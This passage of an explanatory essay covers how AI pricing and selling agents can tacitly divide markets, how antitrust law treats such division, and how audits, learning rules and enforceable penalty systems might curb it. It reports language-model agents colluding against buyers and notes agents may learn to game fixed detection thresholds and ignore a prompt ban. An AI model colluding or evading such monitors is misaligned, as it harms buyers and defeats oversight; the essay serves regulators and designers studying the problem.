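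Estimating what the agent would have earned in a market it avoids is difficult. The 2024 audit requires a seller to charge every possible price occasionally, so that the data show how customers respond. An agent that avoids a market would similarly have to enter it occasionally, which might by itself end a stalled division. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret that fits the data. An agent that has never entered a market has no data from it, so it could fail the audit even if it has a good reason to stay out.

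An audit can also miss forbearance, because the auditor knows only a range of possible costs and passes a seller whose behaviour makes sense for at least one cost in that range. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers with high prices failed when the range was narrow and accurate, but had low estimated regret when it extended far above their true costs. In the two-goods market, good B sells for 70 when one agent supplies it alone, so the other agent has reason to stay out if producing B would cost it 70 or more. Its true cost is 50, but an auditor would need evidence about that cost to rule out this explanation. For a support agent, the auditor could get that evidence by giving a copy of the agent some of its rival's work.

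## What the law forbids and what designers can change

Evidence that two agents stay apart for fear of retaliation would not be enough to prove that anyone broke the law. The Sherman Act, the main US statute on cartels, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. EU and UK law require an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser kind of coordination. Agreeing to keep out of each other's territory is one of the most serious offences in competition law, but companies usually commit no offence if each decides to stay in its own territory, expecting the other to do the same.

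### Staying home without an agreement

The leading US case is about telephone companies. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 left local service to regional monopolies, and in 1996 Congress opened their markets by making them share their networks with competitors. The regional companies were well placed to enter one another's areas but hardly did. Customers sued, alleging a conspiracy, and quoted the head of one company as saying that competing in another's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this didn't make it right.

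In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court majority dismissed the complaint before the companies had to answer it or hand over documents. A complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. The majority saw an obvious explanation other than an agreement. The companies had always been monopolies and were "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing". They also "surely knew the adage about him who lives by the sword". This is close to Edwards's live-and-let-live argument, but the majority used it as a reason to doubt a conspiracy.

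The ruling was about what a complaint must contain, and the Court never decided whether the companies had agreed. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought their conduct was equally consistent with an illegal agreement and would have made them respond. The majority also said that in a traditionally unregulated industry with low barriers to entry, large firms in separate territories "could very well signify illegal agreement". Agents that can start serving a new market within minutes are closer to that description than telephone companies were. But their operators would have an innocent explanation that the telephone companies lacked, because learning programs can end up with separate customers without anyone deciding they should.

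### From a threat to an arrangement

A dispute between two South Australian newspapers shows what can turn restraint into an offence. The Murray Valley Standard, owned by the large publisher Rural Press, had almost no competition in the area around Murray Bridge. In July 1997, the River News, a smaller paper from further up the river, began seeking readers and advertisers in Mannum, a town of about 3,000 people in the Standard's area. Rural Press later estimated the profit from this move at only $5,000 to $10,000.

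Over the next nine months, in conversation and in a letter of March 1998, Rural Press managers repeatedly warned the owners of the River News that Rural Press might start a rival paper in its home area, the Riverland. One of the owners gave a "mild assurance" that the River News would gradually withdraw. After another threat, he told Rural Press that the paper would pull back to a line 40 kilometres north of Mannum. Rural Press took no further steps towards a Riverland paper.

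In the High Court of Australia case *Rural Press Limited v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2003), Rural Press argued that its rival had simply decided to retreat from a commercial threat. Three of the judges wrote that the facts made the conclusion that there was an arrangement "inevitable", and the others agreed. A Rural Press manager had also drafted a letter proposing "an understanding" about where each company would publish. The managing director toned it down and noted his worry about the legal implications, and the company sent neither version. The judges treated the drafts as evidence of what Rural Press wanted, but the arrangement rested on the earlier threats and the rival's assent. The High Court rejected a separate claim that Rural Press had misused its market power.

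Rural Press could instead have said nothing, launched a Riverland paper, and closed it once the River News withdrew from Mannum. Readers and advertisers in Mannum would have lost the same competition, but a court would have had no threats or assurances to examine. This is the predatory entry that Byford and Gans describe, and two agents with access to each other's markets could do it without communicating.

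Even an agreed division can be harmless. Two of the Australian judges imagined two hairdressers on one street who agree that one will serve men and the other women, and they thought it would be surprising if this broke the law. US law is stricter about dividing territories. Stevens called an agreement to stay out of one another's markets "a classic per se violation", meaning that a court treats it as illegal without considering whether it did any harm.

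The EU also treats market sharing as unlawful in itself. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) describes a cartel between the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo. Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018. From January 2020, the two companies stayed out of each other's existing national markets, coordinated their entry into new ones, and made deals to remove the remaining overlaps. According to the law firm Hengeler Mueller's *From Food Delivery under Full Scrutiny*, Delivery Hero sold its operations in Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, and used its veto rights and influence over other shareholders to divide the markets.

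The fines came to €329 million, although they also covered exchanges of confidential information and agreements not to hire each other's staff. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies admitted their part in the cartel. They had communicated to reach the division, although they exchanged much less information for about a year before it began, largely because they disagreed about where each should expand.

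### Agents that never communicate

An illegal agreement is still illegal when software carries it out. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's statement *AI and collusion* (2026) cites two poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement.

A tool that rivals share is a harder case. The law firm Steptoe imagines competitors giving confidential data to the same forecasting system, which then advises each of them to leave the areas where its rivals are concentrated. A marketing tool could similarly steer them towards different customers. But in August 2025, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels that used the same pricing software. The software relied largely on public data, and the hotels didn't have to follow its recommendations. By that reasoning, two companies don't make an agreement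 just by running their agents on the same language model, even if this helps the agents predict each other.

If one agent threatened in writing to enter another's market, and the other promised to withdraw from the first agent's market, the exchange would closely resemble the one in *Rural Press*. A bid at exactly the buyer's maximum price is more ambiguous, because it could be an invitation to divide the contracts or just a high bid. If an agent enters a rival's market and withdraws after the rival retaliates, it leaves only a record of parallel conduct. Its private notes about retaliation might explain why it withdrew, but they are not communication with the rival if the rival never sees them.

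Steptoe quotes a rule of thumb from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission: "if it isn't OK for a guy named Bob to do it", it probably isn't OK for an algorithm either. Bob can lawfully stay out of a rival's market for fear of what the rival would do, so the comparison favours the operator of an algorithm that silently divides markets.

The UK's CMA accepts that the ban on cartels applies only where there is an agreement or concerted practice, but it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without proving either. This power seems better suited to learning agents because it doesn't depend on finding someone at fault. If two agents had stopped experimenting, for example, a suitable remedy might be to make their operators restart the experiments. The CMA's statement is about prices, however, and doesn't mention market division.

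New US rules also concentrate on prices. PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* (2026) describes a growing patchwork of state rules. A rule about how a company sets its prices wouldn't obviously apply to an agent that sets no price because it has left the market.

Laws written for other purposes could also affect how agents divide customers. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that New York's city council voted 44–5 in November to stop businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. In the simulations of Xu and colleagues, agents that charged every customer the same price never divided them, but they colluded far more than agents that could price groups separately. If real pricing programs behaved like these, such a ban could end the division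 of customers but raise prices.

### Whether learned division should be an automatic offence

Some researchers would judge agents by their behaviour instead of looking for an agreement. Hartline and colleagues propose auditing sellers for regret, and Riemer and colleagues would require agents to pass a test before deployment. Xu and colleagues warn against treating learned division as automatically illegal, because prices in their simulations fell as agents divided customers into more groups. An automatic ban would have prohibited the many divisions with low prices as well as those with high prices.

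That result comes from very simple learners, and even they often divided up the customers and charged high prices when they set prices for all the groups at once. Language-model agents have also divided markets at buyers' expense. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that division by more capable agents would be harmless.

There are good reasons not to make market division by agents an automatic offence. Courts can condemn agreements to divide markets without measuring the harm because companies seldom have a good reason to make them. But agents can end up in separate markets for several innocent reasons, including lower costs, and some language-model agents specialised while producing enough to push prices below the competitive level. It makes more sense to treat a lasting division as grounds for investigation, and to base any penalty on what it costs buyers and why the agents stay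 out of each other's markets.

In the United States, *Twombly* makes it hard for customers to start such an investigation. They would need access to the agents to run a forced-entry test, but a court won't order companies to hand over evidence until the complaint already suggests an agreement. The operator can copy its own agent and run the tests itself, which is a reason to make operators explain a division that raises prices, at least to a regulator. This would require changing the law where liability depends on an agreement.

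### Learning rules that abandon inferior actions

Designers could instead choose agents that cannot maintain a division when it requires them to pass up gains. The domination-avoiding algorithms of Nisan and Zerah are one candidate, since they give up any action if some other single action would have done better in almost every past round.

This is a stronger requirement than having no regret about a fixed price. In one of the markets that Nisan and Zerah analyse, the competitive price is 2 and costs are zero. Suppose the two sellers always match prices, charging 4 in ten rounds out of eleven and 40 in the other. Each earns an average of 3.6 per round. A seller that switched to the best fixed price, about 36, would earn only 3.2, so neither regrets not using one. Algorithms that guarantee only the weaker requirement could therefore keep prices far above 2.

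A domination-avoiding seller would stop charging 40, because 36 would have earned more in every round, whether the rival was charging 4 or 40. Once both sellers charge only 4, a price of about 3.2 always earns more, so they abandon 4 as well. This continues until prices are close to 2.

Nisan and Zerah's theorem covers any game with a finite number of actions, though they don't study market division. In the two-goods market, an agent that stays out of good B while its rival sells 60 units would have earned 200 more in every round by selling 20. It would therefore have to enter, and two such agents should end up selling both goods in roughly competitive quantities. The rule would still allow ordinary specialisation, because an agent whose costs were too high to make money from good B could stay out.

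The main drawback is that these agents can't accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A company might want its agent to offer new customers a low price because many will come back, but an agent that follows this rule would learn not to. It also couldn't sustain useful cooperation that depends on short-term sacrifice. If the agent can't calculate what other actions would have earned, it has to keep trying them, including some that lose money. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and nobody has a comparable proof for a language model choosing actions from text.

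Operators have little reason to adopt such a rule voluntarily, because each would give up the extra profit from a successful division. A regulator or a platform would probably have to require it.

### Public rules with automatic penalties

For language-model agents, it may be easier to change the market around them. *Institutional AI* tested a "governance graph", a public rulebook that a computer can enforce. It lists the states a firm can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves a firm from one to another. One program compares the firms' output with fixed thresholds, and another applies the penalties. Fines start at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rise to 75%, then 100%. Firms can earn back good standing.

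The penalties deter a division if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the two-goods market with costs of 40 and 50, division earns each agent an extra 356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which is enough if the agent expects to pay it at least 57% of the time. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance of paying is enough.

The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each: this system, no rules, and a written ban on collusion and market division in each agent's prompt.

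| Rules | Average level of specialisation (0 to 4) | Runs at the most severe level | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.0 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.8 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced specialisation for all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference overall, and the average level rose from 2.9 to 3.6 with two GPT-5 Mini agents. The CMA suggests that businesses consider adding explicit anti-collusion constraints to language models that set prices. Such instructions may be worth including, but given these results, operators shouldn't assume they work.

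The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty. Profits were 16% lower than without rules, but fines account for part of the drop, so it doesn't show that buyers paid less.

The thresholds could also punish ordinary competition. A firm could get relief from a fine only if the concentration index was 0.65 or lower. That is reasonable with costs of 40 and 50, where competition gives an index of about 0.54. But with costs of 40 and 60, firms that competed normally would sell about 53 and 13 units of each good, for an index of 0.68. A regulator that kept the same threshold would deny these firms relief.

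A detector can also make the opposite mistake and miss agents that jointly restrict output, because most of the warning signs depend on how firms share out production, not how much they produce. Suppose two agents kept the market shares they would have under competition but cut the total output of each good from 73 units to 60. The price would rise from about 63 to 70, and each agent would earn about 1,582 per round instead of 1,444. Concentration and specialisation would stay at their competitive levels, but buyers would lose as much as under a full division. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. A better detector would also use prices and total output, but it would need good estimates of costs and demand.

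Someone also has to see every firm's output and be able to collect the fines. A platform that hosts the agents could do both, but a competition authority usually couldn't without new powers.

### Limits on memory and identity

To remove the threat of retaliation in other domains, an operator could run a separate agent for each type of task, as in the support-work example, or a platform could hide the agents' identities from one another. Nobody seems to have tested either change on language-model agents in several domains.

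Separating agents also deprives them of useful information. A billing agent with no access to technical records might not see that a customer is disputing a charge because the service failed. Separation also may not help buyers if the division never depended on threats. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, separation ended the division but raised prices.

Hiding identities conflicts with another safety measure. *Institutional AI* cites proposals to give agents permanent cryptographic identities and tamper-resistant records of their actions, so that others can hold them accountable. Rivals who can see those identities can tell whom to retaliate against in any domain. A platform could avoid this by sharing identities only with regulators. Customers and business partners would then have to rely on the platform to judge whether an agent was trustworthy, and rivals might still recognise one another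 from their bidding.
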